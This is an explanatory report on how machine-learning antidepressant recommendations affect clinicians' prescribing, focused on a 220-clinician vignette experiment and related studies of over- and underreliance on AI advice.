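# How machine-learning treatment recommendations affect clinicians' prescribing decisions

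## Choosing an antidepressant, and what a prediction model offers

Machine-learning software can use data on thousands of earlier patients to estimate which treatment is most likely to help a new one, and show that estimate to a clinician as a recommendation. Such software is a decision support system, meaning that it gives patient-specific advice, predictions or alerts but leaves the decision to the clinician. For example, a program might take a depressed patient's questionnaire answers and list antidepressants in order of expected benefit. The program can help patients only through the prescriptions clinicians write after seeing the list, so its value depends on both the quality of its predictions and how clinicians use them. Antidepressants are well suited to studying that use because prescribers have many drugs to choose from and little basis for choosing between them.

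### Why the choice is mostly trial and error

In *Depression*, the World Health Organization (WHO) describes the condition as low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest in activities, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep and appetite often change, concentration gets worse, and some people have thoughts of dying. Major depressive disorder is the diagnosis for people who have such episodes without the manic episodes of bipolar disorder. WHO estimates that depression affected 332 million people worldwide in 2021.

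The most widely used antidepressants are the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as sertraline, escitalopram and paroxetine, which raise the level of the chemical messenger serotonin between nerve cells. Serotonin-norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors (SNRIs), such as venlafaxine and duloxetine, also act on the messenger norepinephrine. Bupropion and mirtazapine work through other mechanisms. Doctors still prescribe two older groups, the tricyclics and the monoamine oxidase inhibitors, but more cautiously, because a tricyclic overdose can be fatal and monoamine oxidase inhibitors interact dangerously with some cheeses, cured meats and cough syrups.

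The Canadian treatment guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, lists 31 antidepressants, 17 of them first-line, meaning that any of them can be a patient's first drug. Eight antidepressants have evidence of a better response than their comparators, but only by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drugs differ more in their side effects. SSRIs and SNRIs often cause stomach and sexual problems, and SNRIs can raise blood pressure. *From pills to pounds* (Musil, 2026) reports that mirtazapine is among the drugs that add the most weight, while bupropion leaves weight unchanged or lowers it slightly. The guideline matches a few symptoms to drugs, such as duloxetine for patients who also have chronic pain, but for depression with marked anxiety it recommends all the first-line drugs equally. It does not recommend routine use of genetic tests, blood markers or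 brain-wave recordings to choose a drug.

So the prescriber starts with a reasonable drug and waits to see whether it works. An antidepressant may show no clear effect for 4 to 12 weeks (Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues, 2023, *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*). Researchers usually count a patient as a responder if the score on a symptom scale falls by at least half. Remission is a stricter standard that requires the score to fall below a fixed cutoff, such as 8 on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Only about a third of patients remit on the first drug they try.

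In a large US study, Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression (STAR\*D), patients had up to four treatment steps, moving to the next if they had not recovered. *Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder* gives cumulative remission rates of 37%, 56%, 62% and 67% after the four steps. These figures may be too high. *Restoring STAR\*D*, a reanalysis of patient-level data from the second step, found that 63 of the 279 patients in the published analysis of one add-on drug did not meet the trial's entry criteria. Thirty of those 63 already had scores in the remission range when that step began.

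### From patient data to a ranked list

The outcome a model predicts depends largely on the data its builders could get. Clinical trials score symptoms at set times, so a model built from trial data can predict remission. Ordinary health records rarely include these scores, so researchers who use records have to infer whether a drug worked from the patient's prescription history.

*Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* (Hughes, Pradier and colleagues, 2020) predicted whether a patient would stay on a drug for at least 90 days, with at least two prescriptions a month or more apart and enough supply to cover 80% of the days. The reasoning is that clinicians and patients continue what works and drop what does not, which is plausible, though a patient can also keep refilling a drug that does little. *Predicting treatment dropout after antidepressant initiation*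 (Pradier, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) instead predicted dropout, defined as having less than 90 days of medication and no further psychiatric treatment while still using the same health system for other things. Dropout followed 24% of 70,121 medication changes. Sheu and colleagues used improvement as the outcome, which is closer to the clinical question. Experts read the charts of 3,600 patients and judged whether each had improved 4 to 12 weeks after starting a drug, and a language-processing model then labeled the rest of the 17,556 patients in the same way.

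In *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) describe a model that turns a patient's answers into a ranked list of treatments. They pooled data from 9,042 patients in 22 antidepressant trials and trained a small neural network to predict remission under ten treatments: eight single drugs and two common combinations. The network takes in 25 facts about the patient, including age, sex and race or ethnicity. Most of the others are ratings of symptoms such as insomnia, guilt, anxiety, appetite and suicidal thoughts. The treatment is also an input, so the network can compute a probability of remission *f*(*x*, *t*) for a patient with answers *x* under treatment *t*. To rank the treatments, the software holds *x* fixed, runs the network once for each treatment, and sorts the ten probabilities.

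The clinician then sees the drugs in that order, each with its dosing information and probability of remission. The screen also shows the patient's average probability across all ten treatments, the 43% remission rate among patients in the training data, and the five answers that weighed most in each prediction. Benrimoh and colleagues chose to display probabilities instead of a verdict so that clinicians would treat the output as "one more piece of information". Pradier and colleagues suggest ordering reasonable options by the risk that the patient drops out, and a model like that of Sheu and colleagues could compare classes of drug by the chance of response. For one patient in their data, Sheu and colleagues' model gave a 66% chance of response to an SSRI and 51% to an SNRI.

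### What an AUC of 0.65 means

Benrimoh and colleagues tested the network on 875 patients whose data were not used in training, and it reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who went into remission a higher probability of remission than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. An AUC of 0.65 means the model ranks about two in three such pairs correctly.

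With a 50% cutoff for predicting remission, the model was right for 60% of the test patients. Predicting "no remission" for everyone would have been right almost as often, since 57% did not remit. The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so among patients given a 40% chance of remission, for example, close to 40% did remit. For a clinician choosing between drugs, calibration arguably matters more than the AUC.

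An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients against one another, but a prescriber has to compare drugs for one patient. A model that has learned only that people with severe suicidal thoughts recover less often, whatever they take, could have a respectable AUC and still not help with the choice between sertraline and bupropion. In *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish prognostic features, which forecast the outcome on any drug, from predictive features, which forecast different outcomes on different drugs. Only predictive features can guide the choice, and most of the studies they reviewed did not separate the two.

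The evidence for drug-specific signals is mixed. Hughes and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 11 antidepressants and got a mean AUC of 0.65, no better than the 0.66 of a single model that ignored which drug the patient took. But He and colleagues describe a study of escitalopram and the tricyclic nortriptyline in which models reached 0.77 on the drug they were trained on and only 0.57 to 0.62 on the other, as one would expect if the two drugs suit different people. This contrast may be harder to find between drugs of the same class. A model trained on sertraline patients in one trial predicted response to escitalopram, another SSRI, better than chance in a second trial.

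Benrimoh and colleagues project that remission would rise from about 43% to about 54% if clinicians always prescribed the drug that the model ranks first. Their first calculation averages each test patient's highest predicted probability of remission, so it assumes that the model is correct. The second finds that 55% of patients who happened to receive the drug that the model would have ranked first remitted, but it uses the training and validation data, not the held-out test set. Much of the projected gain also comes from one drug, escitalopram, which had the highest remission rate in the pooled trials and which the model ranked first most often. A clinic could therefore perhaps get a good part of the benefit without software by starting most people on escitalopram. Most of the researchers were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health, the Montreal company that built the system, which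 clinicians later used with patients in the AID-ME trial.

Hughes and colleagues made a rougher comparison with actual practice. They measured how often at least one of three suggested drugs had proved stable for a patient, counting only patients with a known result for any of the three. Suggesting the same three popular drugs to everyone scored 60.2%, as did the clinicians' actual prescriptions, which usually contained one drug. The best model scored 62.2%, though the researchers could score its suggestions for fewer than half of the patients. When they added popular drugs to the clinicians' prescriptions to bring the total to three, the score was 63.7%. On this evidence, the model and a fixed list of popular drugs are both roughly as good as a psychiatrist or family doctor.

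The wider field looks much the same in 2026. He and colleagues screened 5,370 records and found 19 studies that modeled two or more antidepressant treatments. AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, but the highest came from models that used brain scans or similar measurements in small samples and were tested only on patients from the same dataset. Only seven studies tested their models on outside data, where results were generally lower. In one of these, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on responders and non-responders) was 70% in internal testing. The researchers tested only one of the study's drug models on outside data, and its balanced accuracy there was 61%. Across the 19 studies, only the ten-treatment model could rank drugs for an individual patient.

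### Relying on a recommendation

A tool of this quality will often be wrong, and it also lacks facts a prescriber would want. The ten-treatment model's 25 inputs do not include blood pressure, other medication or the antidepressants the patient has already tried. Benrimoh and colleagues leave the clinician and patient to rule out escitalopram because of cost, a drug interaction or an earlier failure. They also limited the list to common first-line treatments, so that a patient who gets a poor recommendation still receives an accepted drug. The design depends on the clinician being able to tell when to follow the list.

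Clinicians can rely on a tool's recommendations too much or too little. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation. For example, the tool might rank venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and the doctor prescribes it. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right and better than one's own choice. For example, a doctor who usually starts patients on paroxetine might do so again, even though the tool correctly recommended bupropion for a patient who dreads sexual side effects.

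Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for checking the case oneself, for example prescribing the top drug on the list without opening the patient's medication record. The term describes how the clinician reached the decision, so someone who does this may still prescribe well if the tool happens to be right. When the tool is wrong, two kinds of mistake can follow. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, like the venlafaxine prescription above if the doctor never looked at the cardiac history. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, a doctor prescribes an SSRI to someone who takes ibuprofen every day, sees no alert, and does not think of the raised risk of stomach bleeding.

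Developers of these tools have mostly hoped to do more than avoid such errors. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues identify a common assumption behind the research, that a clinician working with a model will do better than either alone, and test it with 220 US clinicians. The assumption has some appeal because a model can draw on thousands of outcomes that no single doctor has seen, while the doctor knows things about the patient that are not in the model's data. Each might therefore correct the other's mistakes.

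Suppose a clinician and a tool each choose a treatment for the same 100 patients. Both would choose well for 30 of them, only the tool would for 25, only the clinician would for 15, and neither would for 30. Alone, the tool gets 55 right and the clinician 45. If the clinician sees the tool's choice and, wherever the two differ, follows it a fixed fraction *q* of the time, regardless of whether it is right, the pair gets 30 + 25*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 45 + 10*q* patients right. Following the tool more often therefore raises the total, but never above the tool's own 55. To beat the tool, the clinician has to accept its good suggestions much more often than its bad ones. Accepting 15 of the 25 good suggestions and rejecting 10 of the 15 bad ones only matches the tool's 55. Accepting 20 of the 25 and rejecting the same 10 brings the total to 60.

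## How the 220-clinician experiment was built

Jacobs and colleagues invented the patients, asked experts which drugs suited each one, and simulated the model's output, so they could decide in advance when the recommendation would be wrong. They needed to know this to measure whether clinicians accept good suggestions more often than bad ones. With a real model and real patients, it is hard to tell which suggestions are bad, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on a drug they did not take.

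### Five patients and 17 scenarios

The experiment used five patient vignettes. Each gave the patient's name, age and employment status, and how long the depression had lasted. Every patient had already tried one SSRI without success. Each also had one contraindication, a medical fact that counts against certain antidepressants, and one fact that looked like a contraindication but had no bearing on the choice. Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues worked with two psychiatrists to make the patients realistic, according to their preliminary report on the experiment, *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (2019).

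Each clinician went through 17 scenarios in random order. Five were baselines, which showed each of the five patients once without a recommendation. Each of the other 12 showed one of these patients, picked at random, with a recommendation. Eight recommendations were correct and four were incorrect. Each came with no explanation, a placebo explanation, a feature-based explanation or a heuristic-based explanation. Every clinician saw every combination of correctness and explanation. If the split was even, each of these four options appeared with two correct recommendations and one incorrect one.

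The 17 scenarios used only five patients, so each clinician saw the same patients several times. To make this less obvious, Jacobs and colleagues changed the patient's name and age at each appearance, keeping all ages between 33 and 43 so that age would not affect the choice of drug.

Jacobs, in *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, shows the layout of the screen. The patient's details come first, then the recommended drug, then four more drugs in order, then the explanation. The clinician answers four questions:

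1. Which antidepressant would you be most likely to prescribe?
2. How confident are you in this decision?
3. How often do you prescribe this drug?
4. How much did the recommendations help?

The last three use a scale from 1 to 5. The 2021 paper analyzes the drug chosen, the confidence rating and the helpfulness rating. The question about prescribing habits matches another factor in the 2019 report, which was whether the top recommendation was a commonly prescribed drug (an SSRI) or a less common one.

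Each recommended drug had a stability score, the predicted chance that the patient would stay on it, and a dropout score, the predicted risk that the patient would stop taking it. Both scores were based on the group's earlier work with health records. The screen also labeled each recommendation as coming from a different machine-learning model. Without that label, a clinician who noticed two bad suggestions might have dismissed all the later ones.

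### One patient in three versions

One of the five patients has hypertensive heart disease (heart disease caused by high blood pressure), and the incorrect recommendation for this patient was venlafaxine. Switching to this SNRI after a failed SSRI would normally be unremarkable, but venlafaxine can raise blood pressure. *Venlafaxine Tablets, USP* (2026), a current US drug label from Northwind Health Company, reports that in studies done before the drug went on sale, diastolic pressure rose and stayed up in 3% of patients taking less than 100 mg a day and 13% of those taking more than 300 mg, compared with 2% on placebo.

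In the baseline version, the clinician reads the description and names a drug. In the correct version, the same description comes with a list of five drugs that the experts considered reasonable, starting with one they gave their top rating. In the incorrect version, venlafaxine replaces the first drug and the other four stay the same. This is a fairly mild test of bad advice because the clinician still sees four reasonable options, whereas a real tool that made a mistake might get the whole list wrong.

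The first drug's stability score was between 0.70 and 0.80 and its dropout score between 0.01 and 0.11 whether the drug was right or wrong, so clinicians could not detect the error from the scores. They could catch it only by connecting the heart disease in the description with what they knew about venlafaxine.

These scores were also much more encouraging than real records would justify for a typical patient. Hughes and colleagues found that 47% of patients reached a stable treatment with their first prescribed drug. Pradier and colleagues found dropout rates from 21% to 28%, depending on the drug. Venlafaxine had the lowest rate, but it can be a poor choice for someone with hypertensive heart disease, so a real model that ranked drugs by dropout could plausibly make the same mistake as the simulated one.

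### How a choice becomes a score

Five academic psychopharmacologists, who had practiced for an average of 26 years, rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. They gave a drug 0 if it was among the worst choices, 0.5 if it was fair and 1 if it was among the best. The most common of the five ratings became the drug's score for that patient, and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. For example, a clinician who chose venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease would score 0.

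The same ratings determined the recommendations. A correct recommendation was always a drug with a score of 1, and an incorrect one was always a drug with a score of 0. The accuracy of the simulated model follows directly from this. Across the 12 scenarios with a recommendation, its first choices score

(8 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 12 = 0.667.

A clinician who always prescribed the first drug on the list would get the same score. The figure doesn't measure how good real models are. If Jacobs and colleagues had made one in six recommendations incorrect instead of one in three, the simulated model would have scored 0.833.

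The researchers excluded from the accuracy analysis any choice that was not among the 24 rated drugs. The counts of remaining choices below are calculated from the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests, which equal the number of observations minus two in a simple comparison of two groups.

| Condition | Scenarios per clinician | Choices by 220 clinicians | Choices with a score | Score of the first drug on the list |
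|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 1,100 | 893 | no list |
| Correct recommendation | 8 | 1,760 | 1,410 | 1 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 4 | 880 | 710 | 0 |

About one choice in five therefore has no accuracy score. The share is almost the same in all three conditions, between 19% and 20%, so the missing choices probably do not distort the comparison between them. However, they make the average scores a less complete measure of what these clinicians would prescribe.

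The 2019 report scored each treatment choice from 0 to 3, with 0 for the worst choice, 1 for a poor one, 2 for a reasonable one and 3 for the best. The mean score was 1.69 at baseline, 1.75 with correct recommendations and 1.57 with incorrect ones. Only the drop from baseline was statistically significant. The 2021 analysis found the same pattern on a three-point scale, so the main result does not depend on which of the two scales is used.

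### Expert agreement as a yardstick

The choice of scale affects how good the clinicians look. At baseline they averaged 0.357 out of 1 on the three-point scale, which sounds very low. On the four-point scale they averaged 1.69, which is between "poor" and "reasonable" but closer to "reasonable". Perlis (2023), in *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, takes the baseline result to mean that clinicians chose an optimal drug 36% of the time, but that would be true only if nobody chose a drug with a score of 0.5.

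Combining the two reports gives a better estimate. If the three-point scale merged the two lowest ratings of the four-point scale into 0, the published means and standard deviations imply that roughly 20% of baseline choices were best, 32% were fair or reasonable, and the rest were poor, except for about 2% in the worst category. About half of the baseline choices would then be drugs that the panel considered at least reasonable.

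A score of 0 can therefore cover mistakes of very different severity. Jacobs gives two examples of the safety and tolerability standards behind the incorrect recommendations: avoid sedating drugs such as mirtazapine in a patient with fatigue, and avoid bupropion in a suicidal patient because other drugs are safer in overdose. Prescribing bupropion to the suicidal patient could be fatal, while prescribing mirtazapine to the fatigued patient would more likely cause sleepiness. Venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease is somewhere in between. Jacobs and colleagues call it a less-preferred option, and under its label doctors can prescribe it to people with high blood pressure but should control the pressure first and check it regularly.

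The most common rating also does not show how much the experts disagreed. A drug that three experts rate best and two rate worst gets a 1, the same as a drug that all five rate best. If two experts choose one rating, two choose another and the fifth chooses the third, no single rating is the most common.

*Depression in the Elderly. Consensus Statement of the Spanish Psychogeriatric Association* (Agüera-Ortiz, Claver-Martín and colleagues, 2020) shows how often specialists disagree even when they have a chance to converge. The project used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and then answer again. A statement counted as settled only if fewer than a third of the 35 psychiatrists fell outside the range that contained the middle answer. After two rounds, the panel had still not agreed on 7 of 18 statements about antidepressant treatment.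 It agreed more on which individual drugs to avoid. For patients with high blood pressure, it listed only venlafaxine as a drug to avoid, specifically recommended two drugs, and considered several more to be reasonable options.

Expert agreement is thus a better guide to which drugs are wrong for a patient than to which drug is best. Perlis similarly argues that simple prescribing rules, such as avoiding a drug that would worsen another illness, narrow the options, but that the choice becomes more arbitrary when several reasonable drugs remain. A clinician who picks one of those and loses half a point because the panel preferred another has not necessarily made a worse decision. The comparison between correct and incorrect recommendations is more reliable because it contrasts drugs at opposite ends of the panel's scale.

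The experiment's accuracy score measures whether a tool moves clinicians toward or away from what experts would do, so it cannot show any benefit from a tool whose recommendations are better than the experts'. Suppose a model found, from thousands of outcomes, that a certain kind of patient recovers more often on a drug that experts rate as only fair. A clinician who followed the model's recommendation to prescribe that drug would lose half a point.

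### Who took part

Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants on August 17 and 18, 2019, through social media, including an advertisement on a Facebook page for continuing medical education. They also used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves, completed the scenarios online and received a $20 gift card.

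The researchers excluded 20 of the 240 people who finished. Six had less than a year of experience prescribing antidepressants, three gave no medical specialty and 12 were from outside the United States. That adds up to 21, so presumably one person met two of the criteria. The remaining 220 had a mean age of 42.5 and had prescribed antidepressants for one to 50 years, with a mean of 12.

The sample consisted of 195 psychiatrists, 18 primary care clinicians and seven people from other specialties. It differs greatly from the population that prescribes these drugs, since most antidepressant prescriptions come from non-psychiatrists. Primary care clinicians might rely on a recommendation more because they know fewer of the drugs well, but 18 are too few to tell. An unusually high share of participants for 2019, 44%, described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning. People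 who answer an online advertisement for a study like this may be more interested in the technology than their colleagues. The published account mentions no check of medical licenses, which is of some concern because the invitation was open and participants were paid.

### What the experiment can establish

The design is strong because the researchers controlled what each clinician saw. The same clinicians made choices in all three conditions, so differences between conditions can't come from one group being more experienced or more cautious. Random order also keeps fatigue and practice from favoring one condition. If clinicians' scores fall when venlafaxine replaces a better drug at the top of the list, the change on the screen caused the fall. The comparison with baseline measures the effect of the whole display, including the other four drugs and the scores shown on screen.

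Jacobs and colleagues adjusted the analysis for the vignette, the order of the scenarios, and the clinician's specialty, age, experience and familiarity with machine learning. They calculated that 200 participants would give more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the accuracy score. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a smaller benefit from correct recommendations.

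Repeating the same patients may also have hidden some of the effect. On average, a clinician saw each patient once at baseline and 2.4 times with a recommendation, in random order. A clinician who had already chosen a drug for the patient with heart disease might choose it again, whatever was now on the list. A clinician might also remember a drug from an earlier list and choose it when the same patient appeared without a recommendation. Both would make the conditions look more alike than they would with a new patient each time. The experiment also used only five patients, all of whom had already failed on an SSRI, so the results may not hold for people starting their first antidepressant.

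Labeling each recommendation as coming from a different model isolates the effect of a single recommendation, but it also prevents the experiment from showing how doctors respond to a tool over time. In a clinic, a doctor would use the same tool for months and could learn where it tends to go wrong, or might come to trust it too much after a long run of good suggestions. The experiment's rate of one serious error in three recommendations is probably higher than a clinic would tolerate for long.

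No patient took any of the drugs, so the experiment also cannot show whether the recommendations help patients get better. The researchers left out drug combinations and treatments other than medication, and all of their experts came from the northeastern United States. The working conditions were artificial too. Jacobs, He and colleagues note in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* that US primary care appointments average only about 20 minutes, and a doctor has to talk to the patient and choose a drug in that time. In the experiment, the one medical fact that mattered was in a short description on the same screen as the recommendation. A busy doctor might have to find it in a long record, which would make a bad recommendation harder to catch. On the other hand, a doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than a participant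 answering 17 questions for a gift card.

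## What correct and incorrect recommendations did

In a study of 220 clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues, incorrect recommendations made the clinicians' choices worse, while correct ones improved them so little that the difference could be due to chance. The mean accuracy score was 0.357 out of 1 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with an incorrect one. In the table of results, a small p value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and 0.05 is the usual cutoff.

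| Condition | Mean accuracy score | 95% confidence interval | Difference from baseline | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 | | |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 | +0.027 | 0.366 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 0.299 | 0.275 to 0.322 | −0.058 | 0.0018 |
| All scenarios with a recommendation | 0.356 | 0.340 to 0.371 | −0.001 | 0.925 |
| Simulated model alone | 0.667 | | +0.310 | below 0.0001 |

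A drop of 0.058 would result if about six in every 100 choices changed from a best-rated drug to a worst-rated one, or if about 12 moved down one step on the three-step scale. It equals 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which researchers usually call a small effect. The difference between correct and incorrect recommendations was 0.24 standard deviations.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the simulated model was nearly twice as accurate as the clinicians working alone, yet its recommendations didn't improve their choices overall. People using a tool often do worse than the tool would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. On average, people using the AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better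 alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better than the people, and 0.75 among the antidepressant prescribers.

It is less common for people to gain nothing at all from AI help, as the prescribers did with the simulated model. In the pooled experiments, people with AI help did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favor of such gains, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%, so they gained most of the AI's advantage.

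### How the gains and losses canceled out

Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, so the average change is two thirds of the gain minus one third of the loss:

(2/3 × 0.027) − (1/3 × 0.058) = 0.018 − 0.019 = −0.001

Jacobs and colleagues report the means but not this calculation or the others in this section that build on it. The average stayed the same because of the ratio of correct to incorrect recommendations that the researchers happened to choose. If a share *p* of the recommendations were correct, and clinicians reacted to each kind as they did here, their mean score would be

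0.384*p* + 0.299(1 − *p*) = 0.299 + 0.085*p*.

This equals the baseline of 0.357 when *p* is about 0.68, so a model would have to be right about 68% of the time just to do no harm on average. The four-point scores in the 2019 report give a similar break-even point of 65%, based on a gain of 0.063 when the recommendation was correct and a loss of 0.118 when it was incorrect.

The formula also implies that a better model would help clinicians only a little. Going from 67% to 100% correct would raise the model's score by 0.333 but the clinicians' score by only 0.028. This assumes clinicians would treat a perfect tool's recommendations as they treated these, which is unlikely once they had used it for a few months and seen good results.

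Real products would also suggest many drugs that fall between the experts' best and worst choices, so the 68% figure is not a passing threshold for them. The figure also cannot be compared with the AUC of a model that predicts remission.

The break-even point is also very uncertain. The test results imply a 95% range of about −0.007 to 0.061 for the gain from correct recommendations and 0.025 to 0.091 for the loss from incorrect ones, so the break-even point could be anywhere from roughly one third to 100%. If the true gain is zero, even a model that was never wrong would leave clinicians no better off than they were without it. The data also don't establish that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a right one does good, because the difference between the two effects (0.031) is about the same size as its standard error (0.029).

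Still, it is odd that incorrect recommendations lowered clinicians' scores more than correct ones raised them, because the clinicians had much more room to improve than to get worse. Correct recommendations closed about 4% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score (0.027 out of 0.643), while incorrect ones removed about 16% of the baseline score (0.058 out of 0.357).

If clinicians had replaced their own choice with the first drug on the list a fixed fraction *q* of the time, whether or not it was right, correct recommendations would have raised the score by 0.643*q* and incorrect ones would have lowered it by 0.357*q*. They would then benefit from any model more accurate than they are, so the break-even point would be a model accuracy of 36%. The observed gain was about half the loss, but under this assumption it would have been nearly twice the loss.

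Clinicians may therefore have followed bad recommendations more readily than good ones, though the data can't quite rule out that they followed both equally often. One speculative explanation is that the bad recommendations, such as venlafaxine, looked more familiar than the drugs the experts preferred.

### Why correct recommendations helped so little

A correct recommendation always put one of the best answers, a drug worth 1 point, at the top of the list. The mean score with these recommendations was 0.384, so clinicians prescribed something else most of the time. They can have chosen the top drug in at most 38% of the choices that received a score, and probably chose it less often, because some of the points must have come from other good drugs.

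The simplest explanation is that the clinicians preferred their own choice. Professional radiologists behaved similarly in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Showing them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information the AI lacked did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is a mistake if both come partly from the same image.

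Clinicians who can't tell how good a recommendation is may reasonably keep their own choice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians could check a drug against their knowledge of pharmacology, but they didn't know that two thirds of the recommendations were correct, and they couldn't find out from the scores on the screen or the changing model labels.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) that researchers should give participants a chance to understand the artificial world of an experiment. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether participants reasoned badly or lacked the information to do better. The antidepressant experiment has this weakness. A clinician who assumed that an unknown model was no better than an experienced prescriber was wrong about this model, but had no evidence to the contrary.

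The clinicians also did not find out afterward which recommendations had been correct, and most experiments of this kind leave out such feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 included any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people using AI tended to do slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive.

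Prescribers may not learn much faster in a real clinic. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Feedback on antidepressants is both delayed and noisy, because it takes weeks to arrive and some patients improve for reasons other than the drug.

Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, told 223 dermatologists at the start that the AI advising them was 80% accurate. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time.

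The list itself may also have limited the gain, because a clinician who picked the third drug on it instead of the first could get only half a point. This can explain only part of the result. If every drug on a correct list was worth at least 0.5, clinicians who always chose from the list would have averaged at least 0.5. The actual average was 0.384, so at least 23% of the scored choices must have been drugs that were not on the list. A fifth of all choices had no score, and these were presumably drugs outside the list too. If so, clinicians chose none of the five suggested drugs in at least 38% of scenarios with a correct recommendation.

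Showing the other four drugs may also have reduced the harm when the first one was wrong. Showing only one drug might increase both the benefit of correct recommendations and the harm of incorrect ones.

### Too little reliance and too much in the same group

The results seem to conflict. The clinicians did much worse than the model, which suggests that they should have followed it more often. But the only statistically significant change from baseline was that they did worse when the recommendations were incorrect, which suggests that they followed the model too much.

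Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the same contradiction in other experiments. They resolve it by measuring separately how often people take an AI's recommendation over their own choice and whether they do so in the right cases. In one experiment they reanalyzed, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more.

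A rough version of this analysis is possible for the antidepressant experiment. A clinician who took every correct recommendation, and chose as at baseline whenever the recommendation was incorrect, would score

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.357) = 0.786.

The clinicians scored 0.356 with recommendations. Always following the model would have raised their score to 0.667, about 72% of the way to 0.786, and telling good recommendations from bad ones would have added the rest. So following the model too rarely was the larger problem for the average score here. But a clinic could hardly tell its doctors to always follow such a model, because one patient in three would get a drug that the experts rated lowest.

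Küper and colleagues' experiment shows the two errors more directly because it recorded each dermatologist's judgment before and after seeing the AI's advice. The dermatologists rated 24 sets of skin-lesion images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, and could change each rating after seeing the AI's. The researchers made the AI wrong on five of the 24 sets.

In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist moved to the right answer in 139 of these, or 10%. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 of these, or 14%. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so in some of the 82 cases the dermatologist may have become unsure without accepting the AI's answer.

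Missed help therefore outnumbered harmful changes by about 15 to 1. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by about 7 when it was incorrect. Because most of the advice was correct, overall accuracy rose by 1 point. Based on these counts, the AI would have to be right about 69% of the time to avoid lowering overall accuracy. The figure for antidepressants is very close, but this is probably a coincidence because the two experiments measure accuracy so differently.

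The same group can both reject correct recommendations and accept incorrect ones, because these errors happen in different cases. Someone who follows one recommendation in ten, regardless of quality, will miss nine in ten of the helpful ones and still accept one in ten of the harmful ones. Persuading this person to trust the tool more would reduce the first error and increase the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

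A group of clinicians can also both ignore correct advice and follow incorrect advice because different members make each error. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

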